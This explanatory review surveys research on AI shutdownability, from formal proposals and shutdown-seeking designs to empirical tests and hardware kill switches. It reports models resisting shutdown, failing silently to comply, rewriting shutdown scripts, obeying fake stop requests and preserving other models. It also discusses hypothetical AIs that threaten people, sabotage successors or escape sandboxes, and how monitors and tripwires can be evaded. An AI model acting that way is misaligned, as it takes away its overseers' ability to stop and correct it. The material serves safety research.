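The second theorem assumes that an agent can rank any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's proposed solution drops that assumption. People often can't rank two options, and slightly improving one doesn't change that. Someone torn between nursing and carpentry will probably still be torn if carpentry pays £50 a year more.

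Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they shut down at the same time. The fact-finding agent would prefer five facts to four if it shut down on Tuesday in both cases, but would have no preference between four facts with shutdown on Tuesday and 400 with shutdown on Friday. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that, under further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to shut down at each time.

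Suppose an agent finds five facts at each step and will run for either one step or two. It can give up one fact at the first step to block the shutdown button, which raises the chance of a second step from 10% to 90%. An ordinary agent expects 8.5 facts if it blocks the button and 5.5 if it doesn't, so it blocks the button. Thornley's agent instead compares outcomes of equal length. Blocking yields four facts rather than five if the agent runs for one step, and nine rather than ten if it runs for two. Blocking is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the button alone.

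In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way by reducing the reward each time an agent repeated a run length. The agents learned to choose randomly between lengths while still performing well at each length. In unfamiliar environments, they were significantly less likely than other agents to give something up to influence when they shut down.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. In one simple grid game, an agent has two steps to collect coins but can gain three more steps by pressing a button that delays shutdown. The trained agent presses it only about half the time, even if the extra steps would put thousands of coins within reach. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length.

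The loss seems worth accepting if an agent can keep itself running longer only by defying people. It would be a bigger problem if running out of power also counted as shutdown, because a delivery robot might then have no reason to recharge.

Ensuring that a successor can be stopped is harder. If giving the successor a stop command leaves the agent with one fewer fact, whatever the length of the run, the comparison that protected the original agent's button also favours leaving the command out. Thornley's agent would include the command only if its goal at each run length already gave enough weight to having a successor that people can stop.

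### Putting the stop command first

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the stop command strict priority over everything else the agent does. A fixed bonus for obeying the command would be simpler, but it could be too small. Suppose obedience earns 100 points and each task is worth 30. An agent that could finish three more tasks by ignoring the command would obey, because those tasks are worth only 90 points. With four tasks left, worth 120 points, it would carry on. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but the agent could no longer choose between tasks, because infinity plus 30 equals infinity plus 5.

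The proposed solution is to give each option two scores and compare the second only when the first is tied. An Olympic medal table works this way if it ranks countries by gold medals and uses silver only to break ties, so no number of silvers can make up for a missing gold. Here the first score is for obeying the current shutdown instruction, and the second is for doing the task. The agent stops when told to, however much work remains, and doesn't shut itself down when told to continue. When two options are equally obedient, it chooses the one that does the task better.

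They would build the first score into the agent, because it is hard to learn from examples. If the training data show what people preferred but not whether they had asked for a shutdown, the agent learns only which preference was more common. An agent trained mostly on cases where people wanted it to keep running would try to keep running even when told to stop.

Strict priority works best when the agent can tell for certain whether an option obeys the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues note that an absolute rule against killing could stop a robot from driving, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider a stop command clearer. But an agent that plans ahead must also estimate whether it will receive and carry out future commands. If those chances count towards the obedience score, which takes priority, a one-in-a-billion improvement in obedience outweighs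 any amount of useful work. The agent might then do nothing except test its own button, the behaviour Soares and colleagues warned about.

Designers could tell the agent to ignore very small differences, but its obedience could then decline over many modifications unless the first score compared each version with a fixed standard. The score would also have to cover the agent's successors. Nayebi's values for corrigible agents cover successors and also follow a strict order of priority. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build such an ordering into a real system.

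### When an agent keeps its goals

The usual argument is that an agent able to rewrite its goals has a reason to keep them, even when they get in its way. An agent that wants to translate documents will expect fewer translations if it turns itself into an agent that wants something else, so the change is bad by the standard of its present goal. Soares and colleagues cite Stephen Omohundro's term for this, "goal-content integrity", and expect almost all intelligent agents to have a reason to preserve their goals.

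In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues worked out when the argument holds. The agent must predict how a modification will change its later behaviour and judge the result by its current goals. Without the first condition, it might damage its goals by accident while changing something else. Without the second, it might give itself a trivially easy goal, such as translating nothing, and count that as a success.

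An agent that meets both conditions will preserve a shutdown rule only if its goals give it a reason to. Suppose a translation agent's program contains a line that ends the process when someone presses a button, but the agent's goal mentions only translations. Removing the line would let the agent produce more translations, so it can delete its switch without changing its goal. If the goal also includes being stoppable and having stoppable successors, the agent has a reason to keep the switch.

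An agent that preserves its goals also preserves any mistakes in them. If it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it still judges the correction by its current goal, and so has a reason to prevent it. Soares and colleagues point out that it might even pretend to have the intended goal until it is powerful enough to resist. Developers therefore need an agent that keeps its shutdown rule when it modifies itself but lets people change its goals, including the shutdown rule if they got it wrong. Making the agent's goals more stable would help preserve the rule but make it harder for people to correct mistakes.

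Today's self-modifying systems can also lose a switch without having any motive to remove it. In a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which favours high-scoring agents as parents, an agent that had lost its code for handling stop requests might run slightly faster and score slightly higher. Selection could then spread the change. Further training could similarly weaken a learned habit of obeying stop requests. Testing every version's response to a stop request would catch many such losses, but an agent with a motive to resist might obey only during the test.

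### Whether an AI would fear its own successor

If an agent cares about keeping its goals, it may be reluctant to build something more powerful that might not share them. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AI systems able to improve themselves will often have good reason not to. A misaligned successor would threaten its creator for the same reasons that a misaligned AI would threaten people. (Salib uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

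Salib considers an AI trained to make paper clips. Because it earned its rewards by bending wire, it has come to value bending wire rather than the paper clips themselves. It trains a more capable successor using the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips from molten metal is faster, and comes to value casting. The successor does better by the original reward, but it is a rival to the first AI because it will take metal away from bending. Researchers have seen similar errors in real systems. One AI rewarded for opening chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves, and kept collecting them when it had more keys than chests.

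The argument is strongest for successors from a new training run, because even their creator can't easily read the goals stored in their weights. It is weaker for other kinds of self-modification. An agent that edits its tools and leaves its weights alone, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, has less reason to expect its goals to change. Salib accepts that running on faster hardware would be relatively low-risk for an AI. An exact copy would have the same goals as the original, but if the original's goal is to bend metal *itself*, the copy would be a competitor.

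Salib's second premise is about the order in which an AI gains three abilities. An AI will hold back from improving itself if it first becomes able to recognise the danger, then to improve itself, and last to align a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks this order is the most likely because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could decide.

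There has been no such plateau so far. Models that can explain the danger now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. This is only a partial test of the argument, because people still direct that work and the models may have no lasting goals for a successor to threaten. But it does show that a system can recognise a danger in general without avoiding it. An AI may also expect its developers to replace it soon whatever it does, in which case helping to shape its successor could be the better option.

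Even if each AI wanted to hold back from improving itself, competition might push them all to go ahead, as it does companies. Salib's third premise is that AIs could cooperate better than people, because there might be few of them and they might be able to inspect one another's code. But Salib concedes that they would have to understand what they inspected, and reading goals from billions of weights is the same unsolved problem that made the successor dangerous.

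If all three premises hold, people would gain time but not necessarily control. Salib suggests that AIs afraid of more capable systems might stop people from building such systems by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. An AI that built a successor would have a strong reason to give it an off switch, but also a reason to keep control of that switch for itself.

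## Systems whose goal is to be shut down

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no reason to press its own shutdown button. Some researchers would drop that requirement, make shutdown the agent's main goal, and put the button just out of its reach. An agent too weak to reach the button does useful work instead, while one strong enough to worry its designers can also reach the button and presses it. Because the agent's own ability triggers the shutdown, the design doesn't need a monitor. Thorstad also sees no general objection to an agent that encourages its own shutdown, at least when continuing to run would lead to catastrophe.

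### Rewards below zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, showed how the goal of being shut down could arise in AIXI and related agents. These are theoretical agents with unlimited computing power that always choose the action with the highest expected reward. An agent that is shut down receives no more observations or rewards, so being shut down always has a value of exactly zero.

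Suppose such an agent receives a reward of 0.6 at each step of a ten-step job. Carrying on is worth 6 and ending is worth 0, so the agent avoids ending. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, carrying on is worth −4, and ending becomes the best option. Shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't normally change what an agent does, but it does here because the value of ending stays at 0.

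Much simpler programs have found similar escapes. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) mentions one program that killed its own character at the end of the first level of the game Road Runner to avoid losing in the second, and another that paused Tetris indefinitely.

Martin and colleagues suggested using this as a tripwire. Once the agent was competent enough, it would destroy itself instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Designers wouldn't have to specify a shutdown condition that a clever agent might get around. But they would have to give the agent a reasonably safe way to destroy itself, which Martin and colleagues left as a significant unsolved problem.

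### A button behind a barrier

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, turned the suggestion into a design with two parts. The AI's only final goal is to be shut down, and an "unfriendly environment" prevents this until the AI develops a dangerous ability. For instance, designers worried about hacking can lock the shutdown button in a safe that can be opened only by breaking a code. They can also offer the AI access to the safe in return for finished work.

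Goldstein and Robinson argue that the goal of being shut down is safer than most. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may go on making and counting them forever. An AI that has shut down can't keep checking, so any excessive precautions would have to come before it shuts down.

Conitzer's 2026 version puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as possible, and the inner one is deliberately weaker. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits between them. The AI's first goal is to shut itself down with that button, and its second is to help people through a restricted channel, such as text messages.

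Any ability that worries the designers should provide a quick way out of the inner sandbox. If they are worried about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public web page that opens the sandbox as soon as the AI visits it. If they are worried about manipulation, they can have the sandbox open when the AI solves puzzles about what people believe and intend, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating someone.

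Whether the AI works or tries to escape and reach the button depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed. Suppose stopping is worth 100 points to it and a day's work is worth 1. If a day spent trying to escape has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the attempt is worth only 0.1, so the AI works. If the chance rises to one in two, the attempt is worth 50, so the AI tries to escape. The two options are equal at one in a hundred. This calculation wouldn't apply if stopping had the strict priority that Benavoli and colleagues propose for stop commands.

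The design keeps people safe only if developers can instil the goal and anticipate every dangerous ability. The AI also has to stop quickly without doing damage on the way, and people mustn't simply restart it with a harder barrier.

### Instilling the goal

Goldstein and Robinson think shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. For example, an AI could count as shut down when its use of computing power falls below a set level. They would train the AI in environments with a shutdown button and reward it for pressing the button. But they acknowledge that it might learn to value pressing the button rather than being shut down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

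The writer Gwern raised another problem in a comment on Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI*. A general-purpose model might learn to look for the shutdown button only in the small simulated world where pressing it earned a reward, because it could easily tell that world from the one where it did its real work.

Language models can take the goal as a written instruction, but their training also affects how they respond. Conitzer worries that a model trained to complete every objective would put off shutting down until it had finished its second goal. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found a related habit in current models. The researchers inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models, which could check each request's digital signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on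 the set of tasks, and the worst result for a single model was 11.7%. Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine but carried on, citing unfinished work. Nobody had trained these models to seek shutdown, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a goal of stopping would compete with a habit of finishing tasks.

An AI that stops readily may also stop for people who have no authority to stop it. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read, this time without a way to check signatures. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 fake requests, while the model that most often ignored genuine requests on those tasks obeyed none. An AI whose goal was to stop would presumably be even easier for an outsider to switch off, since the outsider would only have to show it how to reach the shutdown button.

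It is also hard to tell whether training has changed a model's goal or only its language. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) proposes an AI that is indifferent to its own continuation, a milder aim than seeking shutdown. Training on 500 synthetic examples shifted all five language features Mao measured towards acceptance of an ending, but Mao acknowledges that a model could write this way while keeping a hidden preference for continuing. A better test would be to put a working shutdown button within the model's reach and see what it does.

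### What counts as shutting down

An AI whose goal is to be shut down also needs an idea of what has to stop. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or the process now running. The statements contained no preferences, but training on them changed the models' choices. For example, models that learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete those weights.

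Hao and Ho then told the models about an identical copy running elsewhere and asked whether it was them. The untrained models said yes in fewer than 1% of their answers. The table shows the results after training, and its last column shows how each definition applies to an AI that seeks shutdown.

| What "I" refers to | When it ends | Answers that the copy is "me" | How a goal of stopping could go wrong |
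|---|---|---|---|
| The running process | When the process ends, even if another takes over | 0% | Copies keep running |
| The weights | When no copy of those exact numbers is left | 70% | The AI has a reason to destroy every backup |
| The model family | When no version is left | 39% | The AI has a reason to destroy its developer's other models |
| The goal | When no system pursues it | 80% | The AI has a reason to attack other systems with the same goal |
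| The preferences | When nothing has them | 83% | The AI may change its preferences and carry on running |

A narrow definition of what counts as the AI may let a dangerous copy survive the shutdown, while a broad one gives the AI a reason to hunt for copies. Goldstein and Robinson mention an extreme case in which an AI that identifies with all its copies tries to destroy the world to make sure none is left. The narrow definition seems safer, provided that people keep control of copying and can stop the copies.

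### Anticipating the dangerous abilities

The AI should become able to break the barrier after it becomes useful but before its abilities become dangerous. The gap between those two points may be small or may not exist. Many coding agents need the internet for their work, so a web page that opened the sandbox would let them shut themselves down almost immediately. For these agents, designers would need a barrier that separates harmful uses of the internet from ordinary ones, and designing one is as hard as writing a good trigger for a monitor.

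*Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a 2023 post that proposes much the same idea, suggests using several "tripwire problems". One might lie just outside the subject the AI is supposed to work on. Another might be visible only to an AI that understands its own situation. Using several problems covers more abilities, but designers still have to think of each ability.

Conitzer notes that an incomplete list of shutdown triggers can still help. If designers leave out skill at biology, an AI that is improving at it may learn to hack first and shut down because hacking is on the list. But this would be luck, since an AI trained mainly on biology might never learn to hack.

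### Harm on the way to the button

An AI that wants to be shut down may misbehave to get people to switch it off, which is partly why Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents. A comment on Goldstein and Robinson's draft explains why threats from such an AI are a particular problem. If an AI that makes staples threatens to blow up a building unless it gets a new factory, people can refuse and switch it off. But if an AI threatens to blow up the building unless it is shut down, switching it off meets its demand.

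One reply in the comments is to shut the AI down as soon as it makes a plausible threat, so that it has no need to carry the threat out. This would lose the work the AI would have done. It also assumes that the AI will make a threat before causing harm, but causing the harm right away might get it shut down faster.

In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson argued that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, because the AI would shut down. In the published version, they treat manipulation as a sign that designers have built the environment badly. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, the designers can adjust the next version. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest a slow shutdown, in which people cut the AI's computing power until it can barely run, so that misbehaving is a worse route to its goal than working. These answers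 are reasonable for an AI that draws pictures, but much weaker for one that controls a power station, where the first attempt at misbehaviour could kill people.

The AI may also do harm to make sure it is shut down. Conitzer gives the example of an AI that first releases other powerful AIs for this purpose. It might also delay pressing the button while it rearranges the world in case its first plan fails. Goldstein and Robinson reply that a reasonable attempt at shutdown would be more reliable, because people might block an AI that first tried to overpower them.

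Whether this reply works depends partly on what people do after a shutdown. An AI that counts only permanent shutdown as success might expect a 10% chance that someone will restart it. Pressing the button at once would then give it a 90% chance of success. If a plan to disable its operators first would give it an 80% chance, it would press the button. But if it expected a 30% chance of a restart, pressing the button would give it only a 70% chance, so it would try to disable the operators first. An AI that wanted only one temporary shutdown wouldn't have this motive, though it might try to prevent people from permanently deleting it while it was off, especially if it also had work to finish.

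Conitzer would tell the AI to shut down quickly and with as little effect on the world as possible. Research on AIs that avoid side effects could help with this, but "as little effect as possible" is also hard to define. Even a careful AI might first help similar AIs shut down if it reasoned that they would probably make the same choice and help it in turn. Conitzer suggests that specifying a shutdown "without outside help from other AIs" might remove this incentive.

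### Restarting with a harder button

Conitzer's most practical worry is that developers won't accept a shutdown. A company that has spent months building an AI might see it shut itself down in its first week, decide the puzzle was too easy, make it harder and restart the AI. After several rounds, the AI would stay on only because its developers had removed the ways it could shut itself down, and its staying on would no longer show that it is safe.

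Restarting can be reasonable if developers first find out how the AI escaped and conclude that the ability is harmless. But they want the AI to work, and every restart brings them closer to an ability they haven't anticipated. Ordinary tripwires have the same problem, but it is worse here because restarts also give an AI whose goal is to stay off a reason to act against the people who restart it.

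Users may put pressure on developers too. If the barrier holds for years, a hospital may come to rely on the AI to schedule its operations, then lose that service when the AI finally solves its puzzle. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves straight away or never solves. The hospital could also fall back on an earlier, weaker AI, but if the newer one got out by using a newly published way to break a code, the earlier version might do the same.

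Conitzer also considers the opposite problem, an AI that spends all its time looking for a way to be shut down. Designers should be able to make it worthwhile for the AI to give up quickly and work for a long time before trying again. But it does have to try again, or it may not notice that it has become strong enough to succeed. Martin and colleagues proved that each time AIXI survives a risk, it grows more confident that it will keep surviving, because it never observes its own end. A real AI that learned in a similar way might conclude from its failed attempts that shutdown was impossible, and keep working after it had become dangerous.

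### Conitzer's conditions for a proof

Conitzer sets out assumptions under which nobody would ever create a dangerous AI. The proof describes an AI by a list of scores, one for each ability. For every dangerous list *c*, there has to be another list *a*, with a lower score for every ability, such that:

- *a*, or anything above it, is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers at some point try an AI with abilities *b*, between *a* and *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
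- That AI immediately gets out and presses the button.
- Developers then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

The proof is by contradiction. If someone had created an AI with abilities *c*, developers would already have tried one with abilities *b*. That AI would have pressed the button, and the developers would have stopped before reaching *c*.

Suppose hacking is the only capability that matters, and that on a 10-point scale a system can escape the sandbox at 5 and becomes dangerous at 8. A system that improves itself in small steps will reach 6 or 7 and shut itself down. This doesn't depend on an outside test, which is an advantage because a fast-improving system can outrun slow evaluations. But if one training run takes the system from 4 to 9, developers get no warning. The new system could still press the shutdown button, but it might also be able to break out of the outer sandbox,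 and the proof doesn't establish which it would do.

The last condition requires the most of people, because developers must switch off one AI and also give up building stronger ones. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all leave the companies room to respond to competitors, so it is hard to imagine them accepting this condition without an agreement that binds everyone.

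Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and wrote them down mainly to show how much could go wrong. Even the more modest hope that adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures can only help seems doubtful. The goal adds a safeguard, but it also gives the AI a reason to frighten people into switching it off.

### Editing the goal and building successors

An AI that can rewrite its own code can shut itself down by replacing the code with a program that does nothing. A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft concluded that a self-modifying AI whose goal is to be shut down would end up inoperable. This is a success for anyone who wants to prevent self-modification, but it makes the design useless to a company that wants an AI to improve itself, unless self-modification happens in separate sessions where the AI can't access the code that keeps it running.

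The AI might instead edit its goal of being shut down. The usual argument about goal preservation gives it a reason not to, and Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may also resist people who try to remove the goal. But an AI that identified with its goal might think that replacing the goal would end its own existence. It could then satisfy the goal by becoming a different agent, which would keep running.

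*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the formal results on goal preservation apply to idealised agents. It is an open question whether systems built on language models keep their goals through many rounds of changes. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports somewhat encouraging results from 54 self-improvement experiments on six models. A shared core of values persisted, and models with complete freedom to change themselves settled on values that favour helping others. But those values agree with the models' original training. A goal of stopping conflicts with much of that training, so it would probably be harder to preserve.

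The AIs that such a system builds are a bigger problem. Goldstein and Robinson argue that an AI building another AI faces the same risks as a human developer, and so would give it the same safe goal. Gwern objected that an AI whose only goal is its own shutdown has no reason to care what its successor does afterwards. Another commenter described an AI that will be shut down once it has built a research assistant. Confining the assistant is easier than giving it safe goals, so the AI does that, hands the assistant over and shuts down. The assistant then tries to escape, and nobody left understands how its confinement works.

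Hao and Ho found that models trained to identify with something that can exist in several places tended to build successors as continuations of themselves. Such a model might pass its goal of being shut down on to its successor, but it would also have a reason to hunt for its copies.

Selection works against the goal even if almost every successor inherits it. If 990 out of 1,000 versions inherit the goal and 10 lose it, the 990 will stop as soon as they can, leaving only the 10 to build the next generation. A loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would speed this up, because it discards agents that no longer run. Developers would have to halt the whole loop whenever a version shuts itself down, rather than discard that version as a failure.

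### The reward fuse

*Reward Fuse*, a short sketch on LessWrong, proposes an AI that gains the goal of shutting down only after something has gone wrong. The AI works for its normal reward until a verified tripwire detects a "malignant state". The rewards then switch to make shutting down the AI's best option, so it shuts down.

The sketch explicitly leaves open how to detect a malignant state and how to protect the tripwire. Conitzer's design tries to avoid the need for a detector by making the dangerous ability the thing that lets the AI reach the button. The reward fuse needs a detector that recognises danger and that the AI can't deceive, so it leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved.

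An AI that knew about the fuse would also take it into account, which brings back the two motives that utility indifference was meant to remove. If shutdown after the switch were worth more to it than normal work, it would have a reason to set off the tripwire, and if shutdown were worth less, it would have a reason to hide its misbehaviour. A rule against setting off the tripwire that no reward could outweigh might remove the first motive, but only while the AI kept the rule. This could work for a system whose goals and program are fixed from outside, but a self-modifying system might change the rule or the fuse.

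Switching the rewards also faces a practical obstacle. Rewards usually shape a language model during training, and the finished model doesn't use them when it acts, so the switch would have no effect without more training.

A more basic objection is that the fuse relies on the same process whose failure it is meant to correct. The AI would enter a malignant state only if shaping its goals by reward had failed, and the fuse also depends on shaping goals by reward. This objection is weaker against Conitzer's design, because training might get the simple goal of stopping right even if it got the more complicated goal of helping people wrong. But if training got both wrong, the AI would ignore the button, and someone outside the system would have to stop it.

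## Keeping the switch out of the system's reach

Telling a model to accept shutdown is easier than building an external switch, so designers should first check whether an instruction is enough. In most experiments, the instruction works most of the time. But the failures depend on wording and setting in ways that are hard to predict, and a self-modifying system may also be able to change its instructions.

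### Telling a model to accept shutdown

In the best-known experiment, whose results Thorstad summarises, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would switch them off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

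When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they explained that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% when they told the model that the instruction outranked every other one.

A Google DeepMind team replied in 2025 that ambiguous instructions explained much of this behaviour. The models were told both to solve the problems and to accept shutdown, and it wasn't clear which mattered more. When the team stated which came first and explained exactly how to comply, all three models it tested stopped resisting, even when told that a more capable system would replace them. The models also complied every time when the shutdown order came after they had finished the problems. If they had a general drive to stay on, they should have resisted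 then too.

This is good evidence against a survival drive in those models, but it is less reassuring about the switch, because a model that keeps running to finish its work is no easier to stop than one that keeps running for its own sake. Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and points out that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. The wording that worked calls for the same caution, because the researchers found it by trying several versions in a harmless setting.

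Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tested 21 agents in ordinary workplace scenarios that contained no malicious request but gave the agent a possible motive for a risky action, such as leaking data or deceiving someone. Agents took the risky action in 15.8% of cases when the motive was to avoid shutdown, compared with 26.0% when it was to save effort and an average of 20.9% across all motives. The scenarios measured several kinds of risky action, so 15.8% isn't the share of stop orders that agents refused. Chen and colleagues suggest that the shutdown rate was lower because safety training has concentrated on shutdown. They also found that adding safety instructions to the prompt gave unstable or limited protection.

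### Tests on the models of 2026

Biyani and colleagues found low failure rates when models could check each stop request's digital signature. Without that check, the average failure rate on command-line tasks rose from 3.6% to about 17%. The worst model, Qwen 3.8 27B, reached 47.5%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 went from 0% to 23%.

Compliance also depended on the reason given for the stop. On the same tasks without signatures, models failed to comply with 31.1% of requests that cited a nearly exhausted budget, but only 3.1% of those that cited a human overseer. Across both sets of tasks, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning that the model kept working without saying that it would refuse or delay. A monitor that checked only for explicit refusals would have missed most of the failures.

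These tests measure what a model does once a request arrives, so an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The tests also didn't give models a shutdown mechanism to tamper with.

Other researchers have tested whether a model will tamper with its shutdown mechanism. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is an independent evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned but could not revise or veto. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports that the model tampered with its shutdown mechanism in 40% of the relevant tests. These tests were scripted and had no added guardrails, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would tamper in normal use. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to comply with at most 8.5% of the signed requests. The two experiments differ too much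 to compare directly, but a model that rarely ignores requests may still tamper often. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that another Chinese safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model safer than its predecessors but still able to disable shutdown software.

*得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (IT之家, 2026) describes a milder case from ordinary work at OpenAI. An internal model assisting a researcher read in a chat that a system update would shut its instance down. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. Instead, it wrote handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key, then used the key to move itself to the new setup. A helpful assistant and a dangerous one might both prepare this way. OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams didn't count the behavior as misalignment, but said a model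 that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

A shutdown instruction also works only if it stays in place. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make agents running on isolated virtual machines fail. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. One agent, Ash, said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again whenever someone new addressed it. Ash had no way to halt its own processing, so it could not have stopped even if it had tried.

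Developers should still tell models to accept shutdown, because doing so takes almost no effort and usually helps. For a system that could do serious harm, they also need a switch that works even if the model doesn't follow that instruction.

### Separating the system from its switch

The system should have no write access to its trigger, sensor or switch. For a coding agent, this means running the monitor on another machine, under an account whose password the agent never receives. The sensor also needs information that the agent doesn't write. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent wrote the logs from which it removed the markers, whereas network equipment that counts the data leaving a building would be harder to fool.

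Permissions don't block every way a system could tamper with its switch. At a company where AI writes most of the code, the system may also write the monitor's code, and an engineer may install that code without reading it closely. People, or at least a different system, should therefore write and check the few files the switch depends on.

Different parties should hold the parts of the mechanism, so that neither one careless employee nor one thief can disable it. Suppose five organisations each hold a cryptographic key, and the system can run only if enough of them approve. If a thief has a 5% chance of getting each key, and each holder is unreachable 5% of the time, the number of keys required has these effects:

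| Keys required | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that too few holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring three keys protects fairly well against both problems, but the calculation assumes that the holders fail independently, which they might not if all five relied on the same AI for advice. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they had information that other models were present. An AI that serves as a monitor or holds a key might therefore fail to stop another AI, even if it wouldn't be shut down itself.

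Any change to the trigger, sensor or switch should stop the system. A separate computer can calculate a fingerprint of the monitor's files and compare it with an approved one. The fingerprint is a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even a single character. Routine maintenance would also change it, so staff would have to stop the system before updating the monitor and get the new fingerprint approved before restarting. The system loses some working time, but this procedure prevents an attacker from passing off tampering as maintenance.

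Finally, the system should stop by default. One way to do this is to give it permissions that expire. An agent might need a new password every hour to reach the company's servers, and the monitor would issue one only after a successful check. Disabling the monitor would then cut the agent off within an hour. A shorter period would stop a dangerous agent sooner, but a brief fault in the monitor would also be more likely to halt a safe one.

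### Chips that need permission to run

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) applies these principles to the chips that run AI. The design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each chip. Each block controls a simple function the chip needs, such as addition or routing data, and performs it only while the block has a usage allowance.

The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. To increase it, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser, such as a regulator. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns the signed message, called a licence. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to the allowance. Each operation uses one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

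The block checks signatures with a public key that the manufacturer builds permanently into the circuit. A public key can verify a signature but can't create one, so the chip holds no secret for a thief to extract. The random number stops anyone from reusing a licence. It has 128 binary digits, so even after a million chips had renewed their licences for five years, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be less than one in a trillion trillion.

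Petrie's design relies on licence renewal because a "stop" signal might never arrive. A stolen chip could be in a shielded room with no internet connection, but it can't run for long without new licences, and nobody has to find the chip to withhold them.

Using many blocks makes tampering harder. If blocks fail independently, an attack that works on any one block 99% of the time but has to work on all 1,000 blocks in a chip would succeed on only about one chip in 23,000. A flaw in a shared design would break that independence, so Petrie proposes mixing several designs, including one without any cryptography. In that version, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret binary digits, and each monthly licence has to contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would have seen at most half the digits and would have to guess about 25 of the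 next 50. At one attempt per second, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year.

Some blocks could also include detectors for physical interference that reset the allowance to zero, so that an attack on the switch triggers a stop. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

### How ready the chips are

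Nobody has built such a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls Petrie's the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch, but describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account.

A weaker version could come sooner. Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes putting the licence check in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Existing chips could support this within a year if they can verify their firmware, block a return to older versions and store data securely. Public documents suggest the H100 can do all three. The firmware version would be open to physical attacks, though these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

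*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chip licences that cover a fixed amount of computation. When a licence runs out, the chip either shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using such licences as a "pause button" for large training runs. It identifies forged licences as a key risk, so protecting the authoriser's keys is as important as protecting the chips.

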